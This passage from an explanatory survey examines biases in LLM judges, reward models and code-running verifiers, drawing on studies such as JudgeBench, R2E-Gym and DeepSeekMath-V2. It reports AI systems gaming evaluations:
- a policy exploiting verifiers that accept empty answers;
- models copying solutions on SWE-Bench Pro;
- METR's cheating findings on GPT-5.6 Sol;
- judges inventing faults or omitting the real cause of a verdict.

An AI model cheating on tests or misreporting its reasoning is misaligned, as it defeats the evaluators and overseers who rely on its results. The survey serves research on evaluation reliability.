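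*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with newer models. On its 475 factuality questions, judges had to find the one accurate answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6%, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 75.5%. The best factuality score in the published table, 87.2%, came from LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge. On mathematics, Gemini did better than the Skywork model, scoring 89.8% to its 77.6%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long answers, also found that generative judges did better on reasoning, with most scalar models scoring only around 70% on mathematics.

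Neither JudgeBench nor *RewardBench 2* tests popular misconceptions as such. JudgeBench uses GPT-4o's mistakes on exam questions, which few people would have an opinion about. Some of the wrong answers in *RewardBench 2* contain subtle errors that a model was told to insert. Its labels are also a problem here, because Malik and colleagues counted an answer as accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed on it. Two models are most likely to be wrong together about a falsehood that is common in their training text, and a judge that shared the misconception would then be marked correct.

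### Misconceptions with invented citations

The most recent test built on misconceptions is in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers had a language model rewrite true and false answers from TruthfulQA. In 500 pairs, it made the false answer assertive and the true one hesitant. In another 500, it added invented citations and academic jargon to the false answer, while the true one stayed plain. The table shows how often three generative judges, using their default reasoning, picked the true answer.

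| Judge | Confident tone | Invented citations | Citations, with a warning | Citations, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The confident-tone results suggest that these judges know most of the facts in TruthfulQA, since they picked the true answer even when it sounded hesitant. The questions have been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training, and uncatalogued misconceptions could be harder. But a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why Gemma did no better than guessing once the false answers had citations. Invented support misled the judges more than tone did, as with the professor's false claims in the study by Wang and colleagues.

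A judge can recall the truth and still not use it, as the self-review column shows. In this test, the judge analysed its own verdict for bias and then decided again. Self-review corrected only 28 of the 106 pairs Claude had got wrong. Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. A warning about authority cues, given before Claude judged, corrected 62. The warning may work partly by making judges discount citations in general, which would not lower accuracy here because only false answers had them.

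None of these studies tests scalar reward models and reasoning judges on the same misconceptions. Yin and colleagues tested no scalar models, and they put the cues in the answers rather than having a user state the false belief. Shapira and colleagues had users state false beliefs, but scored the replies only with scalar models. Comparing their results therefore can't show which kind of judge is more likely to reject a myth the user believes.

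## Verifiers that run code, tests or tools

Whether a judge rejects a popular myth depends largely on what it remembers, but a verifier can judge a program by running it and checking the output, without relying on memory.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, judges patches (sets of changes to existing code) in this way. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug, and writes its own patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the other set already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, in case the patch has broken something else. The verdict $V$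 on a patch $p$ is a product over all $k$ tests:

$$V(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{test } i \text{ passes with } p]$$

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes the verdict 0. Two patches that behave the same way in every test get the same verdict, even if one comes with a confident explanation and the other with an apology.

### A confident patch that fails

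Suppose a user reports that the function `median` returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 2.5. A model submits the following patch with the message "The fix works, and I have covered every edge case."

```python
def median(values):
    # Robust, complete fix: averages the two middle
    # values, exactly as the definition requires.
    s = sorted(values)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return (s[n // 2] + s[n // 2 + 1]) / 2
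    return s[n // 2]
```

The comment describes a correct patch, but the code does something else. Python counts list positions from 0, so with four values the patch averages positions 2 and 3, which hold the numbers 3 and 4. The test for the bug fails because the patch returns 3.5 instead of 2.5. The patch still passes an older test on the list 1, 3, 5, but it needs to pass both. It would still return 3.5 if the comment and the message were deleted.

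Developers can accept or reject a patch on its test result alone, as SWE-bench Verified does, but they can also show the result to a judge, or let a judge choose what to run. If the judge sees the patch and the message along with the result, the author can try to explain a failure away. The message might claim that the failing test uses an outdated definition of the median, and a judge that finds this convincing could accept the patch. But a judge that ignores every such explanation could reject a correct patch, because tests are sometimes wrong.

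When the judge chooses what to run, the message can affect which evidence it collects. If the message says that every edge case is covered, the judge might run nothing, or it might try only the list 1, 3, 5, see the correct answer, and approve. Its verdict would then be wrong even though every result it saw was accurate.

### Choosing among software patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a verifier that runs tests with a text-based verifier on the same patches. Their 32-billion-parameter coding model attempted each SWE-bench Verified problem 26 times, and each verifier picked one of the 26 patches. A pick counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

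The test-based verifier could not use those hidden tests, so another model examined the project and wrote new ones, ten at a time. The verifier kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed. The text-based verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model, read the bug report, the patch and the trajectory (the coding model's reasoning, its actions and the result of each action). It answered YES or NO without giving reasons, and its score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

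| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Text-based verifier, patch only | 37.6% |
| Text-based verifier, trajectory without thoughts | 41.4% |
| Text-based verifier, full trajectory | 42.8% |
| Test-based verifier | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

Tests alone beat text alone by only four or five problems out of 500. The generated tests were often too weak to help. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many didn't reproduce the bug, and many failed even with the correct fix. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", Jain and colleagues' term for tests that pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones.

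Jain and colleagues argue that the text-based verifier relies heavily on the coding model's thoughts, which would be a form of approval bias, but their results support this only weakly. Removing the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, or about seven problems, while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the actions and their results, which can include good evidence such as an error message. The verifier runs nothing itself, but its input includes these execution results. Their best evidence is a single wrong patch that the verifier accepted. One of the two passages it attended to most began "Great! The fix works", and the other was a claim that the edge cases were handled. Attention alone doesn't show that these passages changed the verdict.

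The combined verifier first keeps the patches with the highest text scores, then adds each one's text score to the number of tests it passed. The text score lies between 0 and 1, so passing one more test outweighs almost any difference in text score. A wrong patch with a high text score can be selected only if it passes at least as many tests as the other remaining patches, but ties are common when the tests are weak. A correct patch can also be dropped in the first step if its trajectory reads badly, however many tests it passes. The filter still raised the overall result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it limited the damage from toxic tests.

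*SWE-RM* (2025), a follow-up on text-based verifiers, argues that a verifier's ability to pick good patches isn't a sufficient measure of its quality, and that accuracy and calibration matter just as much. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the patches it scores at 0.8 are correct. A verifier can rank patches well and still be poorly calibrated, because adding the same amount to every score changes the calibration but not the order.

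### Rules and models for checking mathematics

Rule-based checkers, which compare a model's final answer with a reference, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the checkers' errors on 8,000 answers from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's labels as ground truth, and these closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000 answers.

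Over 99% of the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86%. It fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. On general science questions, one widely used rule-based verifier recognized only 47% of correct answers. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, so this weakness may grow as models improve.

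These mistakes have nothing to do with approval, because rules that fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours" do so regardless of the answer's tone. Huang and colleagues recovered some of the wrongly rejected answers by having a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised recall by about three points and kept the share of accepted answers that were correct above 98%.

The second opinion also gives every wrong answer that the rules rejected another chance to be accepted. Among the rejected answers, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recognized 59% of the correct ones, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The study also found that several small generative verifiers accepted answers with no mathematical content, and one policy learned to exploit this fault in training. A verifier that outputs only a verdict rarely accepted such answers. This design lets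 a language model overrule the program's rejection, whereas in the patch verifier text mostly breaks ties between test results.

### Judges that decide when to run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python while it reasons. The judge writes some reasoning and code, receives the output, and continues until it gives a verdict, running code at most three times.

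In one example, a user asks for a letter written in all capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge writes code to check both requirements. Both answers contain enough Os, but answer B includes lowercase text, so TIR-Judge picks A. Qwen3-8B, TIR-Judge's starting model, counts by reading. It finds 23 Os in A and 20 in B, then writes that B has more and picks B, partly because B is "more detailed in content". Running code prevented an error here and removed an opportunity to reward detail instead of correctness.

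Access to Python was not enough by itself. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct answer of two.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Code (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |

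Without extra training, access to Python made the judge better on mathematics but worse at comparing programs. The last column shows the combined effect of tools and training. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with Python switched off. The judge with Python was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety questions.

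The reward in training may explain part of this difference:

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1])$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label, $R_t$ is 1 if the judge used its tools without errors, and $R_f$ is 1 if its output has the required format. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, $R_f$ is 1 only if the judge runs no code. A judge that matches the label after running code on such a question therefore earns 0.1 instead of 1. Xu and colleagues added this rule to prevent pointless tool calls, but it discourages judges from checking answers to the kind of question where approval bias is most likely. Much of the helpfulness data came from HelpSteer3, so those labels also record human preferences.

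Python is also of little use for checking facts. On the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge scored 64.8%, about 20 points below Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of the same size. On mathematics, TIR-Judge scored 84.1% and led by 6.5 points. TIR-Judge evaluated all four answers together, while the scalar model scored them one at a time. Even with that difference, the gap on facts is too large to support the claim that tools improve a judge on every task.

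### Adding checks to a preference score

Some designs keep a scalar reward model and add checks to it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, in which a language model called the router reads the question and decides which checks to run. One check extracts requirements such as a word limit, writes Python to test them and runs it. Another lists the factual claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. The evidence comes from the language model's own memory or from a Google search. RewardAgent then adds the results to a preference score $r_{\text{RM}}$:

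$$r(x, y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x, y)$$

Here $A_x$ is the set of checks that the router chose for question $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$ on answer $y$. Peng and colleagues set all the weights, $\lambda$ and $w_i$, to 1.

Approval bias can return through the preference score. Suppose the reward model gives the true answer about the brain 0.3 and the flattering answer 0.5. If the factual check adds 1 to the true answer and 0 to the flattering one, the true answer wins by 1.3 to 0.5. But if the router doesn't call the check, or the check gives both answers the same result, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. A check that relies on a model's memory can even give the point to the flattering answer.

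The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent did well in Peng and colleagues' tests. In the hard RM-Bench pairs, the flawed answer is more attractively presented. In the hard IFBench pairs, the wrong answer breaks only one of the user's requirements.

| Judge | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench knowledge | IFBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, the scalar model inside RewardAgent | 34.6% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
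| GPT-4o mini alone | 15.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.1% | 74.4% | 64.0% |
| RewardAgent, memory only for facts | 60.2% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| RewardAgent, Google search for facts | 59.7% | 60.7% | 76.1% |

ArmoRM scored the flawed but attractive answer higher in about two-thirds of the hard RM-Bench pairs, and RewardAgent did so in about 40%. The factual check in the better version of RewardAgent used no outside source, so its gain came from prompting the model more carefully, not from a tool. When Peng and colleagues replaced this check with a direct score from the same model, accuracy on all the RM-Bench pairs they used fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Listing the claims on which two answers differ probably helps because it leaves out most of the presentation. Using Google search slightly lowered accuracy on RM-Bench and led to about a dozen fewer correct judgments on the 154 JudgeBench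 pairs, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant text.

The evidence for running code is clearer. Replacing the Python check with a direct score lowered accuracy on IFBench from 75.5% to 60.4%.

Accuracy also depended on which check the judge ran. When RewardAgent was built on a small Llama model, always calling the appropriate check instead of letting the router choose raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%. The version built on GPT-4o mini gained only two points, so its router was already choosing fairly well. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues added flattery or claims such as "I have already checked this" to the answers, so their results don't show how easily such wording can change which checks a judge runs.

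### Tests that reject correct work

A test encodes one person's idea of what correct code does, which can be too narrow. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

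One problem asks for a patch that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the original developers chose but the description doesn't mention. A working patch that uses another name fails before any test checks its behavior. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

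The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 found hard, and unfair tests can make a problem hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faulty ones among the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, but noted that its estimate depended on how strictly one judges a problem.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

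The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken one, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models must be passing some broken tasks. This is partly because tests can also be too lenient. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete fixes through as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the reviewers working with agents did so in 4.1%.

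Overly strict tests can be biased towards solutions that resemble the original developers' patch, rather than towards what people like to read. They also favor a model that has seen the patch in its training data. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled in its chain of thought a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

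### Passing without doing the task

A policy can also pass by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task as intended. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied patch may be correct, so testing the code can't show that the model copied it.

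In June 2026, this kind of behaviour made one of the main measures of AI progress almost unusable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR (2026), the organization that evaluates AI systems and estimates their time horizons, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

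| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes data on several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports the resulting interval as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the estimates robust.

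The automatic scores were not enough to determine which estimate to use. Someone also had to decide which attempts were cheating, which depends on what the task was meant to allow. If a language model makes that decision by reading the policy's own account of its work, a plausible account could influence the verdict, even though every score came from running code.

### Questions with nothing to run

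If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, there is no expected output that a program can compare the advice with. The consequences may take years to appear, and the person would never see how the other choice turned out. An explanation can contain only true statements and still confuse its reader. A test could measure whether readers answer questions correctly afterwards, but that requires readers and measures the explanation's effect on them rather than a property of the text.

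When facts are disputed, a judge can search for sources but still has to decide between them. A judge asked whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment would find studies on both sides and have to weigh their methods. A confident answer that cites only one side could influence the judge, as invented citations did in the tests on misconceptions.

Many questions are only partly checkable. Suppose the user asking about the job wants an answer under 100 words, and both answers comply. RewardAgent's Python check would correctly give each answer a 1, so the scalar reward model's scores would determine whether the honest advice or the flattery ranked higher, just as they would without the check.

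## Biases that reasoning judges and generative verifiers add

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and writes no explanation. A judge that compares two answers in one prompt, or explains its verdict, can make mistakes that a scalar model can't. It can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, prefer an answer it wrote itself, or reject an answer for a fault that isn't there.

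### Text that looks like reasoning

When Wang and colleagues placed the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers in a pair, DeepSeek's models chose the second answer more often. If the true answer about the brain comes first and the flattering myth follows the phrase, the myth looks like a correction, though neither answer has changed. Wang and colleagues call this superficial reflection bias. They suggest that models treat whatever comes last as the conclusion because, in their training text, long reasoning leads up to a final answer.

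They present the bias as a weakness of reasoning models, but DeepSeek-V3, which gives its verdict without reasoning, showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues used the same phrase in JudgeBiasBench, and their results don't show that the bias is specific to reasoning models either. The table gives bias sensitivity rates for the phrase and for moving the better answer from first to second place.

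| Judge | Reflective phrase | Better answer moved to second place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.7% | 30.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that does not reason at length, was by far the most sensitive of these judges to the phrase. The three reasoning judges had rates close to those of Kimi-K2-Instruct. Some of their changed verdicts are probably due to chance.

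Qwen3-8B's low rate may be misleading because the test always puts the better answer first, and Qwen3-8B strongly favors the first answer. The phrase can change a verdict only if its effect outweighs that preference. Before Zhou and colleagues added the phrase, Qwen3-8B was right on 87.0% of the pairs, compared with only 66.4% of the unaltered pairs from the same dataset in the majority-claim test.

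The presence of reasoning alongside an answer can be enough to mislead a judge too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found this by comparing judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning that produced it. The effect was similar when a model judged its own answer immediately after writing it, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the judge wrote the reasoning itself.

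A scalar reward model's input doesn't include a phrase placed between two answers. But if an answer includes its reasoning or opens by appearing to reconsider, that text is part of the input, and the model could learn to reward it.

### The order of the answers

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. To measure it, researchers can compare the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first, $a_1$, with its accuracy when the better answer comes last, $a_2$. Over both orders, the share of verdicts that go to the last answer is

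$$\frac{(1 - a_1) + a_2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_2 - a_1}{2}$$

A judge without position bias picks the last answer half the time, however accurate it is. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in both orders on their four preference datasets. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy when the better answer came first, and the second is the accuracy when it came last. The last row applies the formula to each judge's averages.

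| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | Distilled Llama (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 60%, 85% | 39%, 93% | 61%, 72% | 84%, 70% |
| Orca-DPO | 71%, 82% | 59%, 91% | 73%, 68% | 73%, 69% |
| Py-DPO | 76%, 79% | 61%, 93% | 81%, 86% | 82%, 76% |
| Truthy-DPO | 73%, 78% | 59%, 79% | 62%, 71% | 69%, 76% |
| Share of verdicts for the last answer | 56% | 67% | 53% | 48% |

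Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently favor the last answer. But the preference is about three times as strong in DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before judging. The distilled Llama model favors the last answer only slightly, and on Orca-DPO it favors the first. Reasoning seems to have reduced a bias that DeepSeek's models already had.

The study's factual questions, which had ten options, also fit poorly with the idea that judges treat the last answer as a conclusion. In chemistry, V3 answered 57% correctly when the right option came first and 37% when it came last, so here it favored the first option. R1 scored 92% and 91% in the same two positions. Order probably matters little when a model knows or can work out the answer.

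R1's rate of 7.9% on JudgeBiasBench doesn't rule out a preference for the last answer. The benchmark counts only verdicts that become wrong when the better answer moves from first to second place. A judge that favors the last answer would be more likely to pick the better answer after that move, so it would get a low rate and look unbiased.

Warning a judge about position bias does little to reduce it. On Truthy-DPO, a prompt telling R1 to give every position equal attention barely changed its accuracy in either order. Worked examples made the bias worse, lowering R1's accuracy from 74% to 62% when the better answer came first and leaving it at 78% when that answer came last. In the published example, the instructions recommend the first option and the correct answer is the third, so R1 may have learned to avoid whatever comes first.

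Judging each pair in both orders is a more reliable remedy. If the two verdicts disagree, the result can count as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided, but it also cancels the effect of a reflective phrase between the answers, because the phrase favors a different answer in each order. It doesn't cancel the effect of flattery, because the flattering words move with their answer.

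### A judge's preference for its own wrong answers

Models often rate their own answers highly, but a strong model's answers may deserve it. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written each answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so position bias could not explain the results.

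Their main measure covers the pairs in which the other model is right and the judge's own answer is wrong:

$$\text{harmful self-preference} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which only the other answer is right}}$$

When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B without reasoning still picked it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on general knowledge. Stronger models tended to have higher rates, even though they were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong answers. Take 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and suppose that a strong judge wrote the right answer in 90 of them. It picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10. It is then right in 88 of the 96 pairs where it favors itself, or 92%, but its harmful self-preference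 is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

A high harmful self-preference rate doesn't necessarily mean that a judge recognizes and favors its own writing. A judge that solves the problem again and repeats its mistake will prefer any answer with that mistake, whoever wrote it. The rate counts this judgment error along with bias. A test could separate the two by giving the judge another model's answer with the same wrong result.

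Chen and colleagues then had the same models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and harmful self-preference fell. It was lowest in models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's long chains of thought, though that fine-tuning may have changed more than the length of their reasoning. Harmful self-preference fell more in mathematics and programming than on general knowledge, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps less with recalling facts.

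The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, to compare the win rates judges gave their own answers with the win rates from reference judgments. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, favored their own answers, and not necessarily less than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. The judges saw only final answers, so they couldn't have recognized their own chains of thought. Reasoning may have helped less here because many open-ended questions have no single correct answer that a judge could work out for itself. The two studies also measure self-preference differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

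A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't score its own higher. It might still give higher scores to text that resembles the output of the language model it was built from, since reward models inherit other preferences from their base models. None of these studies tested that.

### Invented faults

A judge can give the right score for a reason that is false. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how training can encourage this. They trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its faults and give it a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs but had not marked where the faults were. If the output had the required format, the verifier's reward depended only on its score $s'$ and the expert's score $s$:

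$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a simple case. The verifier gives it 0.5, but its critique describes a division by zero that never occurs. The verifier still gets the full reward of 1, so training makes the false criticism more likely along with the correct score.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses to provide its training data. The verifier's reward then became

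$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a rating of 0 for the complaint about division by zero cancels the reward for the correct score.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. A benchmark of scores alone would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement. However, the meta-verifier that supplied these ratings also supplied the reward in training. The verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, so experts need to confirm the gain.

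Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier wrote several analyses of each proof, and a reported fault counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed faults received the top score. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, but the process can still label a flawed proof as complete if every analysis misses the same fault.

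The same method helped with a form of self-preference. A model that wrote and graded a proof in the same output tended to rate it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the model's assessment of it. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it rates the proof worthless and accurately explains why, and nothing if it rates the proof perfect.

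A scalar reward model can also give the right score for the wrong reason, but it doesn't state a false reason that someone might believe. A judge that prefers the flattering answer about the brain could invent a fault to justify rejecting the true answer, although inventing faults is not in itself approval bias. Generative verifiers have also made the opposite mistake of accepting answers with no content, and retraining has reduced this.

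### Judges that debate

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a debate between a judge and a critic. The judge scores two answers and explains its scores, the critic responds, and the judge can then revise its verdict. The exchange continues for three rounds. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree, so if the judge first chooses the true answer about the brain, the critic may argue for the myth.

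Ma and colleagues measured how often the verdict stayed the same after they changed the prompt. These are the results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic.

| Change to the prompt | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers swapped | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| One answer made longer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
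| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Judge asked to reason about the task first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round with all nine combinations of judge and critic, and mostly did not recover. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

Part of the effect is probably general instability. The last change in the table asks the judge to reason first, which should help rather than mislead it. Yet in every combination, on both of the study's datasets, the first round of debate reduced consistency more for this change than for the majority claim. On MT-Bench, the average losses were 10.5 and 4.0 points. If debate mainly made judges more willing to follow a majority, the majority claim should have caused the larger loss. Each debate gives the judge another chance to change its verdict, and the study doesn't report how often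 verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so it can't show how often debate replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

The choice of critic made a large difference. GPT-4o mini's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 79.3% to 64.8% after three rounds with a second copy of itself as critic. Consistency was 83.1% with a critic modified so that answer order couldn't affect it. That critic was built on a different model, so the modification may not explain the whole improvement.

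Panels whose members don't argue did better. In this design, several judges give separate verdicts, and another model, the meta-judge, selects one or writes its own. Consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own verdict given four judges' verdicts, its consistency under swapped order rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the study's other dataset, but consistency under a majority claim rose only from 74.0% to 75.2%. Developers can similarly average the scores of several scalar reward models, but those models can't influence each other's scores.

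### New, inherited and reduced biases

In the table, an inherited bias is one that judges can have without written reasoning.

| Bias | Effect of reasoning | Possible in a scalar reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective phrase between answers | Inherited, no clear reduction | No |
| Order of answers | Inherited, usually reduced | No |
| Claim that most people prefer an answer | Inherited, usually reduced | No, if it scores answers separately |
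| Preference for its own wrong answers | Inherited, reduced on questions with known answers | No, but it might favor similar text |
| Flattery and confident tone | Inherited, reduced in some comparisons | Yes |
| Invented faults | New | No |
| Verdicts that change in debate | New, because debate needs written arguments | No |
| Accepting answers with no content | Inherited or new, depending on the verifier | Yes, in principle |

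## Whether a judge's written reasons show what moved its verdict

When a scalar reward model scores the flattering answer about the brain higher, a developer can't tell from the number that flattery was the cause. A reasoning judge might write that the answer is "warm and encouraging", and a developer who reads this can discard the verdict or change the prompt. Reasoning judges could therefore be safer even where they are just as biased, because people could see and correct the bias.

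A judge's written reasons can reveal bias only if they include whatever influenced the verdict. Judges sometimes support correct verdicts with unsound critiques or invent faults, but a reader can often catch a false reason by checking it against the answers. A reason that is true of an answer but isn't why the judge chose it is harder to catch. For example, if B is more detailed than A, a judge swayed by B's flattery can correctly praise the detail without mentioning the flattery.

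### Changing one cue and reading the reasons

The standard test changes one irrelevant cue and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Suppose a judge is given the two brain answers with a note that an expert wrote A, and it picks A because it is "clearer and more complete". A researcher then moves the note to B, and the judge picks B for the same stated reason. The answers haven't changed, so the note must have caused the switch, unless the judge's verdict also varies when the prompt stays the same. If neither explanation mentions the note, both leave out a cause of the verdict.

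A judge that ignored the note has no need to mention it, so leaving it out counts against the written reasons only when the verdict changed. Mentioning the note also doesn't always mean that it influenced the verdict. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed majority in order to dismiss it.

Research on question-answering models found that they often followed a hint in the prompt but rarely mentioned it in their chains of thought. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the same method to judges.

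### Dates and authors that the explanations left out

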